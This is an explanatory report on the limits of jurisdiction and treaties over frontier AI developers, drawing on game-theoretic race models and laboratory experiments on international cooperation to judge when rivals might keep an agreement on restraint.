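# Can international rules bind competing AI developers when no regulator has authority over all of them?

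## Why no regulator can reach every AI developer

International AI governance is the attempt by states, companies and international bodies to set common rules for developing and using artificial intelligence. Its hardest cases concern frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies compete with one another, most are based in the United States or China, and each is subject to the laws of some states but not others. No world legislature can make rules for all of them. Whether treaties, international bodies, market conditions or pledges could bind them all instead depends first on the law and partly on incentives.

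In a simplified case, a company incorporated in state A trains a model in a data centre in state B and sells access to it over the internet to customers in state C. A rival in state D trains a similar model under looser rules. The government of C then decides that every such model needs a safety test before anyone uses it. C's power over either company depends on its jurisdiction, which *Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2014) describes as the legal authority of states to set and enforce rules for acts on or off their territory.

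### Grounds of jurisdiction

Lawyers divide a state's authority into making rules (prescription), deciding cases (adjudication) and securing compliance (enforcement). International law is much stricter about enforcement abroad than about the other two. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, traces the difference to the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which an international court considered whether Turkey could try a French national over a collision on the high seas. A state with a sufficient connection to conduct abroad may make rules for it and judge it, but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

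In the example, A, B and C all have a connection to the first company. B's is the strongest because the data centre is on its territory. A can rely on nationality, since a state may regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. A company usually has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. C can regulate sales within its borders and invoke the effects principle, under which a state may act on foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. A US court stated that principle in 1945, in a case against the Aluminum Company of America. The European Union (EU) has since relied on it in antitrust cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google.

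The effects principle is harder to apply when the harm has not yet happened. If C fears that someone could use the model to attack its power grid, C cannot yet point to an effect on its territory. It might turn to the protective principle, which covers foreign conduct that threatens a state's essential interests. Kamminga calls this an uncertain basis because the conditions for using it are ill-defined. Universal jurisdiction, which lets any state prosecute an act wherever it took place, covers only certain international crimes, such as genocide and torture.

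These principles overlap, and states choose whichever suits their policies. Even a single court can set different limits in different cases. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice rejected US airlines' challenge to the reach of the EU's emissions trading scheme, but in 2019 it held that the "right to be forgotten" did not oblige search engines to remove links outside the EU. Several states may therefore claim authority over the same training run, with no settled order of priority among them.

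### From making a rule to enforcing it

C can write a law that applies to A's company, as the EU has done with its AI Act for models sold in the Union. But without B's consent, C's officials cannot enter the data centre in B, inspect the chips or question the staff; Kamminga describes such action as absolutely unlawful. Within its own borders, C can fine a local subsidiary, seize local assets or shut the company out of its market. How much that hurts the company depends on how much it has in C and how badly it wants C's customers.

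Even these tools may fail against the rival in D, because it may have no office, property or sales in C. The rival may also release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so that people in C can use the model without buying anything from its maker. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a very capable model of this type, as The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reported.

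A company's home state can also resist another state's rules. In 1982 the United States forbade non-US firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it passed a law to penalise foreign firms that dealt in property expropriated by Cuba. Other governments protested and adopted blocking statutes, which prohibit companies from complying with a foreign law. Kamminga records that the United States eventually suspended enforcement of both measures. Extraterritorial rules (national rules applied to companies or conduct abroad) therefore have less force when another powerful government is willing to shield the company.

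### How a treaty reaches a company

A state's consent removes the legal obstacle. Police already investigate abroad and courts recognise foreign judgments under agreements between the states concerned. A treaty could similarly give inspectors from C, or from an international body, the right to enter data centres in B.

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and AI companies are not states. A treaty duty reaches a private firm only if the firm's state joins the treaty, passes a law that places the duty on the firm, and then applies that law. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture works this way for individuals, requiring each member state to give its courts power over torture committed by its nationals. An AI treaty that required safety tests would need each member state's legislature to make testing compulsory and an agency in that state to check that companies had done it.

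This chain can break at any link. If D never joins, its company has no obligations under the treaty. If A joins but passes no law, A is in breach of the treaty, but its company has broken no rule that applies to it. The need for domestic law matters for AI because the United States had no federal AI framework in prospect and China had discussed a comprehensive AI law without enacting one, as the legal scholar Jianyun Huang observed in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Either country might be able to carry out part of a treaty using older statutes or administrative powers, but a broad treaty would probably require new legislation in both.

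A state can also fail to act even when it has the duty and the means. The International Court of Justice found that Senegal had breached the torture convention by failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, but the finding was against Senegal as a state and did not itself put Habré on trial. States can also withdraw from agreements. The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and then imposed sanctions on companies that did business there, including foreign ones, so firms that had made plans based on the agreement were exposed to sanctions.

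Staying out of a treaty does not always protect a state's nationals from prosecution under it. Kamminga points to conventions on torture and terrorist bombings whose members may prosecute people from non-party states. But those conventions deal with grave crimes, and a prosecuting state normally still has to take the accused into custody. A company that keeps its staff, chips and money in D would still be hard to reach.

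### Three meanings of "bind"

Saying that a rule binds a company can mean that the company has a legal duty, that it would suffer for a breach, or that it behaves differently because of the rule. Any of these can be true without the others. After Washington suspended enforcement of the 1996 Cuba law, foreign firms still had a duty on paper but risked little by breaching it. A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers or employees even though no court could enforce the promise. A rich company may pay a fine every year for breaching a legal duty without changing its behaviour.

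Behaviour can also change where penalties are weak. Huang's example is the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets technical standards for air travel. States that depart from its standards need only notify it, yet adoption is nearly universal. Huang's explanation is that states can see how their peers behave. That may be right, but airlines also need other countries to accept their aircraft. Adopting a standard on paper is also easier than following it.

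The last meaning is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the rule. If a developer always meant to test its models, even perfect compliance with a testing rule is no evidence that the rule works.

### Who the frontier developers are

No official list of frontier developers exists, and the boundary shifts with each release. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, combines its results in an Intelligence Index. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six developers had a model scoring above 50 on the index in July 2026, up from two in early June. Google was not among the six. However, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Google's newer Gemini 4 models took the first three places in the general ranking on Arena, a website where users vote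 between anonymous answers.

The two measures differ in places because Arena records what users like, while the index is built from tests. In late November, OpenAI had no model in Arena's general top ten, though Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second that month. Together, the two measures support a list of about nine companies.

| Developer | Home state | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
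| Anthropic | United States | Highest index score in July (60) |
| OpenAI | United States | 59 on the index in July; second in November |
| Google | United States | First three places in Arena's general ranking, late November |
| SpaceX, owner of the former xAI | United States | 54 on the index in July |
| Meta | United States | 51 on the index in July; fourth in Arena's general ranking, late November |
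| Moonshot AI | China | 57 on the index in July, third overall |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | China | 51 on the index in July |
| Alibaba | China | Ninth in Arena's ranking for web interface coding, late November |
| DeepSeek | China | 22nd in the same coding ranking |

The Chinese companies have been catching up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. After the release of Kimi K3, the German broadcaster DW put the lag at just a few months.

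Every company in the table is based in one of two countries. None is based in the EU, which has to rely on its market to influence them. The United States has an even stronger position in hardware. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House figure that the country has 74 per cent of the world's compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models.

Shareholders have less control over these companies than their size might suggest. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no votes.

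OpenAI's structure is different but has some of the same effect. A non-profit foundation owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove its directors, though Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, notes that many of the same people sit on both boards. Elon Musk has a clear voting majority at SpaceX, which went public in June, as Boston 25 News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* reported. Whitehead credits Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta with pioneering this model of founder control. An outside investor who wanted any of these companies to slow down would have few votes.

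In China the state is sometimes a voting investor in AI developers. When DeepSeek first took outside money, investors had to accept a partnership without voting rights under its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Only China's state-backed AI fund kept its votes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, as The Business Times' *China's cash-hungry tech firms rush to tap Hong Kong markets* described, but it still depends on public money. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* calls it a favourite of state funds. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications firms and other public-sector clients provided 43 per cent of its revenue from models installed on customers' own premises.

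A government with legal authority over an AI company may not want to restrain it. Kumari reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow AI development, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China.

### Regulatory arbitrage and free riding

Even a determined home state faces two further problems. The first is regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a place with weaker rules. In the example, A's company could shift its training from B to a state that requires no tests. Huang argues that developers gravitate toward the weakest jurisdiction, but names no AI company that has moved to escape a safety rule. The nearest case among the nine developers concerns company law within a single country. Musk moved SpaceX to Texas after a Delaware court struck down his pay package at the carmaker Tesla, in a ruling that was later overturned. Whitehead describes the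 Texas business court as friendly to directors.

A company can move its registered address more easily than its data centres, and its home state can sometimes pull it back. Moonshot AI had placed its business under an overseas holding company but unwound that structure after a new action by Chinese regulators, as The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reported. How far a frontier developer could escape regulation by relocating therefore depends on whether its home state would let it leave and whether it could find chips and power elsewhere.

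A company can free ride without moving, by benefiting from others' restraint while showing none itself. If A's company delays a dangerous model, people in D are safer too, and D's company gains time to catch up or take customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this argument about China. Kumari reports that he favours pacing AI development so that safeguards can keep up, but warns that Chinese projects could overtake American companies if those companies slow down by more than their present lead. Amodei runs one of the competitors and has an interest in how the race is described. However, the same reasoning applies to a Chinese developer, which would have equally little assurance that its American rivals would hold back if it did.

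A can limit arbitrage by itself, with rules that apply to its companies wherever they train. Those rules cannot stop free riding, because the company that gains from A's restraint is under D's authority. To prevent free riding, restraint must also be worthwhile for D, even after A has held back.

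## Game theory: when rivals keep an agreement without an enforcer

An agreement is self-enforcing, and needs no court or world regulator, if each party prefers keeping it to leaving or cheating, given how the others would respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such an agreement would hold. Nobody has measured the payoffs of an AI race, so the numbers below only illustrate which facts matter and in which direction.

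The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, which dates from work at the research organisation RAND in the 1950s (*The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND, 2025). In the original story, two arrested accomplices each decide whether to betray the other. States A and D from the earlier example face a similar choice between restraint and racing. Suppose each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A does better by racing whatever D does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, and the same is true for D. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising beforehand to hold back does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

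### Repetition and the speed of detection

If A and D face this choice repeatedly, each can hold back for as long as the other does and threaten to race forever once it discovers that the other has cheated. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

Let T be the payoff in each period for cheating while the other side holds back, R the payoff for mutual restraint and P the payoff for mutual racing. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the present one, and n the number of periods before the other side detects cheating. A state that keeps the agreement earns R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat earns T for n periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

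δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. δ must then be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period and at least about 0.84 if it takes four, because a cheat collects the high payoff for longer and is punished later.

The weight δ also reflects the chance that the rivalry will continue into the next period. If the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending each period, δ cannot exceed 0.8, and the agreement can survive a detection delay of one period but not of four. If both sides know when the race will end, neither has a reason to hold back in the last period, so neither can threaten to punish cheating in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the agreement fails from the start.

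The argument fails if one period of cheating wins the race for good. The cheat then earns a winner's payoff V in later periods instead of P, so V replaces P in the formula. If V is at least as large as R, no δ below 1 is high enough. Caring more about the future does not help, because the cheat does at least as well in later periods as it would have by cooperating. Some advocates of racing hold this view of AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes one of them as saying "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," but rejects the conclusion.

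*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, argues that AI development meets none of the conditions it lists for cooperation through repeated play: patience, endless play and perfectly observable actions. Actions need not be perfectly observable, since the agreement above can survive four periods of undetected cheating. The objection about endless play is more serious for anyone who expects AI to give one side a decisive lead, because that would end the repeated play.

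Much then depends on how far ahead a party could get by suddenly breaking the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning. An agreement that relies only on monitoring may look fragile by this measure, because the parties could abandon it suddenly.

### Why agreements with many members stay small

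Free riding becomes easier with more than two states. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no third party can enforce, once as a decision about who joins and once as a repeated game. In both models, when many states share a resource, a treaty achieves little more than the states would without one.

A simple linear version of the joining decision shows why. Suppose each of ten identical states gives up 1 unit of payoff if it restrains itself, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. A state that restrains itself alone loses 0.7, so none does. If the members of an agreement do whatever is best for them jointly, three members would not restrain themselves, because each would give up 1 to gain 0.9. Four would, because each would gain 1.2, for a net gain of 0.2.

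The agreement then stops growing at four members. An outsider already gets 1.2 without restraining itself and would get only 0.5 by joining. None of the four members wants to leave, because the other three would then give up restraint and everyone would get 0. If all ten states cooperated, each would get 2.0, but this would not last, because a state that left while the other nine continued would get 2.7.

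Higher stakes do not enlarge the agreement. If the benefit doubles to 0.6, restraint is worthwhile for as few as two members, and the other eight states can benefit without restraining themselves. Full cooperation would be worth 5.0 to each state, so free riding causes a greater loss than before.

Barrett's repeated game also requires an agreement to be "renegotiation-proof", which means that the parties would still want to carry out a punishment after someone cheated. A grim trigger can fail this test because ending restraint also hurts the states that impose the punishment, so they may prefer to forgive the cheat and start again. If a state expects to be forgiven, the threat does little to deter it from cheating.

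AI differs from the ten-state example in two ways that may help. The leading developers have only two home states between them, and small agreements are the ones that hold. A state that could itself build an uncontrollable system may also have less to gain from staying outside an agreement. When four states out of ten cut pollution, everyone gets some benefit. But one developer that builds a system it cannot control could undo the restraint of all the others, so a state that stays out might destroy the benefit it hoped to enjoy for free.

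### Penalties on outsiders

In the ten-state example, joining an agreement whose members restrain themselves lowers a state's net payoff by 0.7. A penalty of more than 0.7 for staying out would make every state prefer to join. Nordhaus (2015) applied this idea to climate policy in *Climate Clubs*. Members of the club keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

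Nordhaus simulated 15 regions under 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 or $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, every region joined once the tariff reached 2 per cent. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

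In one example, the United States decides whether to join a club of high-income countries with a $25 carbon price. Without a tariff on non-members, it gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion outside and gains $35.5 billion inside, so joining is worth $44.1 billion a year. Most of the change comes from tariffs the United States would collect as a member, and the rest from tariffs it would avoid.

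The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the price, while the harm from a given tariff does not. Likewise, a market penalty large enough to make an AI company test its models might be far too small to make it stop building them.

A club's size also affects whether states join. Suppose each member of the ten-state club adds 0.1 to the penalty on outsiders. A state facing eight members would rather join than accept a penalty of 0.8, but a state facing six would rather accept 0.6 than join. Nordhaus found a similar effect at a carbon price of $100 a ton, where most regions stayed out and the few members could do them little harm. A club without the United States or China would lack one of the largest markets and authority over some of the leading developers.

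These results rely on two assumptions about trade. The first is that small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, so members want to carry out the punishment, which removes the weakness of the grim trigger. The second is that outsiders do not retaliate, because Nordhaus assumes that states would first change trade law to forbid it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, discussed later, did use trade restrictions.

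### What rivals know about one another

Models designed for AI races add the risk that the winner causes a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a random level of capability and lets it choose its level of safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

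The table applies their formulas to one case. Enmity is at its maximum of 1, so each developer considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to 2, so natural ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
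| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, because each team has a smaller chance of winning safely and so less to lose by cutting corners. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters far more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Knowing rivals' capabilities also usually increases the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. When enmity between teams is low, however, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

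The finding on information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it for two states. In their model, better performance only makes a state more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. Higher decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous. When decisiveness is high and the states are hostile, the earlier finding holds, and public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. When decisiveness is low, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close gain too little from cutting corners to take the risk. In the case the paper plots, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager concede that the parameter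 is hard to quantify.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of its missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits their model, but they do not test the model against a full set of races.

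The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In a version where the loser can cause one too, both states spend less on safety, because each pays for its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other. That version may be closer to AI, where several companies run powerful models at the same time.

Neither model includes an agreement, so "information" here means knowledge of a rival's capability. Knowing that a rival has broken a promise has a different effect, because the threat of retaliation in a repeated game depends on it. Inspectors who checked compliance might reveal both capabilities and violations. Their reports could deter cheating and also show two hostile states that they are equally capable.

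### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field, is a trust dilemma. This is a coordination game in which each side most prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side most prefers to race while the other holds back. According to the paper, superintelligence is so dangerous that a state would not build it if it believed its rival would not. Mutual restraint and mutual racing would then both be stable, and the states would need enough confidence in each other to reach mutual restraint, the better outcome.

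*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone must lose security. But the formula has no term for a disaster that harms both sides, so it leaves out the main reason for restraint.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is harder to dismiss because it includes such a disaster and still predicts a race. In its model, states race even when they expect a net loss, because moving first is still better than following. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. The reasoning is strongest when a state believes its rival will race regardless, since holding back would then give up the prize without removing the danger.

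*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which either side can be right. Each of two states chooses either to race, accepting a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or to pause, which removes that risk but slows it down. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C in a disaster. The model's formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states.

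| Case | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between the two thresholds, it is a coordination game, in which each state will pause if it expects the other to. Above the upper threshold, each state pauses whatever the other does. If racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, mutual restraint can hold only if the states think a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. With a 5 per cent risk, that figure rises to about 2.9.

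Unequal states can reach a different outcome. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice, with the other settings as in the first row. When C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the pause gives the laggard its only real chance of winning. This outcome resembles Amodei's warning about China, though the danger is greatest when the laggard fears disaster less than the leader assumed when it chose to pause.

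Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would be very harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that states set up from 2023. This evidence shows concern, but gives little indication of whether either government would give up a chance of winning. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

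### Restraint with hidden progress

The model by Roussel and colleagues has a single round, so nobody can respond to cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed and watch each other. Safety research advances at a steady pace whatever the firms do. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

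The result depends on three numbers: how much a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), how much its rival's progress lowers them (β), and the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed (g). Racing by both firms is stable when the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens, is at most (1 − g)α. Pacing can be stable when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, only racing is stable below a hazard of 0.5, both are stable from 0.5 to 1.0, and only pacing is stable above 1.0. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of top speed, these cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing possible at a lower hazard because the firms give up less by waiting for it.

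Between the cut-offs, each firm's choice depends on the other's. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3396 if it slows down briefly and 0.3448 if it races at once, so slowing down alone leaves it slightly worse off.

Secrecy matters most in this middle range. Companies train models before releasing them, so a firm can race in private and build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing at a hazard of 0.6 breaks down if a rival takes longer than about 0.09 units of time to notice cheating. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61, nearly seven times as long. These units are abstract and don't translate into months. Above 1.0, pacing survives any delay, because cheating is too dangerous to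 be worthwhile even in secret.

These results assume that there are only two firms and that both know the hazard. A third developer could overtake them while they held back. Disagreement about the hazard could also be enough to start a race. If A's company puts the hazard at 0.9 and D's puts it at 0.3, D's company prefers to race whatever A's does. A's company would rather both held back, but if it expects D's to race, its best response is to race too.

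## Experiments and statistics on international agreements

The models above predict what calculating players would do. Economists test such predictions by paying volunteers to play the games in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and can change one rule at a time. Scott Barrett, whose treaty models appear above, and the economist Astrid Dannenberg ran several such experiments with students in Germany. They designed the games to study climate change but presented them to the students using only chips, cards and cash.

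### A danger point that players know or must guess

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment with 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1 for a common pot, and every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But everyone in the group suffered a large loss unless the pot reached a threshold. Students had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

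Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200. Similarly, some knew that the loss would be €15 each, while others knew only that it would be between €10 and €20. A computerised spinning wheel set the unknown numbers after everyone had contributed.

| What the players knew | Average contribution, out of 200 chips | Groups that avoided the loss |
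|---|---|---|
| Threshold and size of loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Size of loss only | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The payoffs explain the collapse, because uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine members give 15 chips each, the tenth can give 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more €1 chip within that range lowers the risk of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the member who gives it. With the usual €0.05 return, that member still loses €0.80 on the chip, although it returns €2 to the ten members together.

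Students were also less likely to keep their pledges when they did not know the threshold. About four in five then gave less than they had pledged, although the average pledge was slightly higher. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged, and each of the two failures came from one person who gave far less.

Cooperation can survive a little uncertainty about the threshold. With these payoffs, a €1 chip would pay for itself if the possible thresholds spanned fewer than about 16 chips instead of 100. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to a summary of this research in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals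 and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

AI developers are more like the students who had to guess the threshold. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before its developers lose control of it, so each developer can hope that one more step is safe. The students who knew the threshold respected it because missing it cost them €15. A treaty could also set a definite number, such as a limit on the compute used for training, but crossing it would have consequences only if someone imposed a penalty or the limit happened to mark a real danger.

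Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce cooperation, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 cost of a fair share, so no student had reason to doubt that disaster was worth avoiding. Governments and companies disagree about whether the possible harm from AI is large enough to be worth preventing.

### Pledges that other players review

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, governments set their own targets and then review one another's progress. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this approach with 195 students in 39 groups of five. Each student had 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, and each chip contributed paid every group member €0.05. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching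 zero only if the group contributed all 100 chips. In that range, contributing a €1 chip was worth €0.45 on average to the student who gave it and €2.25 to the group as a whole.

Every group chose a target, made pledges and contributed in two stages, and everyone could see everyone else's choices. Ten groups did nothing more. In the other 29, members also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6. Ten of these groups graded after the pledges, nine between the two contribution stages, and ten at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

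Students who gave no grades contributed 46 per cent of the value of their chips. Those who expected grades at the end contributed 60 per cent, which lowered the average risk of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent. But the groups varied so much that a difference this large in contributions would appear by chance about 11 per cent of the time. Earlier grading had no clear effect on contributions. Grading raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. In all four versions, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge.

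A few free riders could undermine cooperation in a group. The six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.66 members who contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 groups that gave at least 75 chips had an average of 0.09 such members. Students who had been willing to cooperate gave less once they saw others giving little.

In one respect, the experiment's conditions favored pledge and review, because everyone could count the chips. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that climate pledges are hard to compare because countries express them in different units. An AI company's effort on safety would be even harder to measure. On the other hand, a poor grade from an anonymous student is a mild sanction, and a government or company might care more about public criticism.

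### Making trade depend on cooperation

Nordhaus's climate club relies on outsiders not retaliating against its tariffs. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), Barrett and Dannenberg allow retaliation in their version of the club because they think a promise not to retaliate would not be credible. They later published the work as *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (2022).

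The experiment had 600 students in 120 groups of five. In each of 25 rounds, a student played either a red card, which contributed to a common good, or a black card, which did not. In the first five rounds, black always earned 3 tokens (€0.12) more than red. The group then voted on whether to link the common good to trade, and voted again every five rounds. In the linked game, contributors and non-contributors imposed tariffs on each other. When trade was valuable, red then earned more than black if at least three of the other four members also played it. When trade was less valuable, all four had to play it.

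Barrett and Dannenberg compared three voting rules. Under the first, a single member could impose linkage on the group. Under the second, linkage needed three votes out of five when trade was valuable and four when it was less valuable. The third required the same number of votes, but anyone who voted for linkage then had to play red for five rounds. They tested each rule on 20 groups at each value of trade. The table covers the final five rounds. Its contribution rates, calculated from the published results, are averages over all 20 groups, linked or not.

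| Voting rule | Valuable trade: groups linked | Valuable trade: contribution rate | Less valuable trade: groups linked | Less valuable trade: contribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 80% | 79% | 75% | 59% |
| Majority | 85% | 86% | 40% | 49% |
| Majority, with commitment | 95% | 96% | 75% | 81% |

In the first five rounds, before any vote, contribution rates had been between 40 and 49 per cent. Linkage could therefore raise cooperation greatly, but when trade was less valuable, most of the gain depended on the commitment. A state that expects large profits or military advantages from AI would be in a similar position, because trade would be worth less to it by comparison.

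The commitment is also the least realistic part of the design. A student who had voted for linkage could not play black, whereas a state can sign a treaty and break it. Barrett and Dannenberg defend the rule by arguing that international law obliges states to comply with treaties that are in force, but a legal obligation does not guarantee compliance as the experiment's rule did.

Attempts at linkage could also backfire. When trade was less valuable and one vote was enough, all 20 groups tried linkage at the first opportunity, and their average earnings fell from 11.3 tokens per round to 10.8. After a failure under the one-vote rule, groups failed again or gave up on linkage in 15 of 18 cases. The majority rule with commitment was slower to start but safer, because linkage began only when enough members had joined to make it worthwhile for the rest.

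### Simulated AI races

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising includes secret research, new technology and rivalry between real countries, all of which are missing from these experiments. Its teams usually represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024.

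Most games had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. Five larger games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Teams agreed to slow the development of the most advanced AI or develop it jointly in only a "few games" (the paper gives no exact number). After such an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Teams that waited until the end to negotiate seldom found terms that suited both states.

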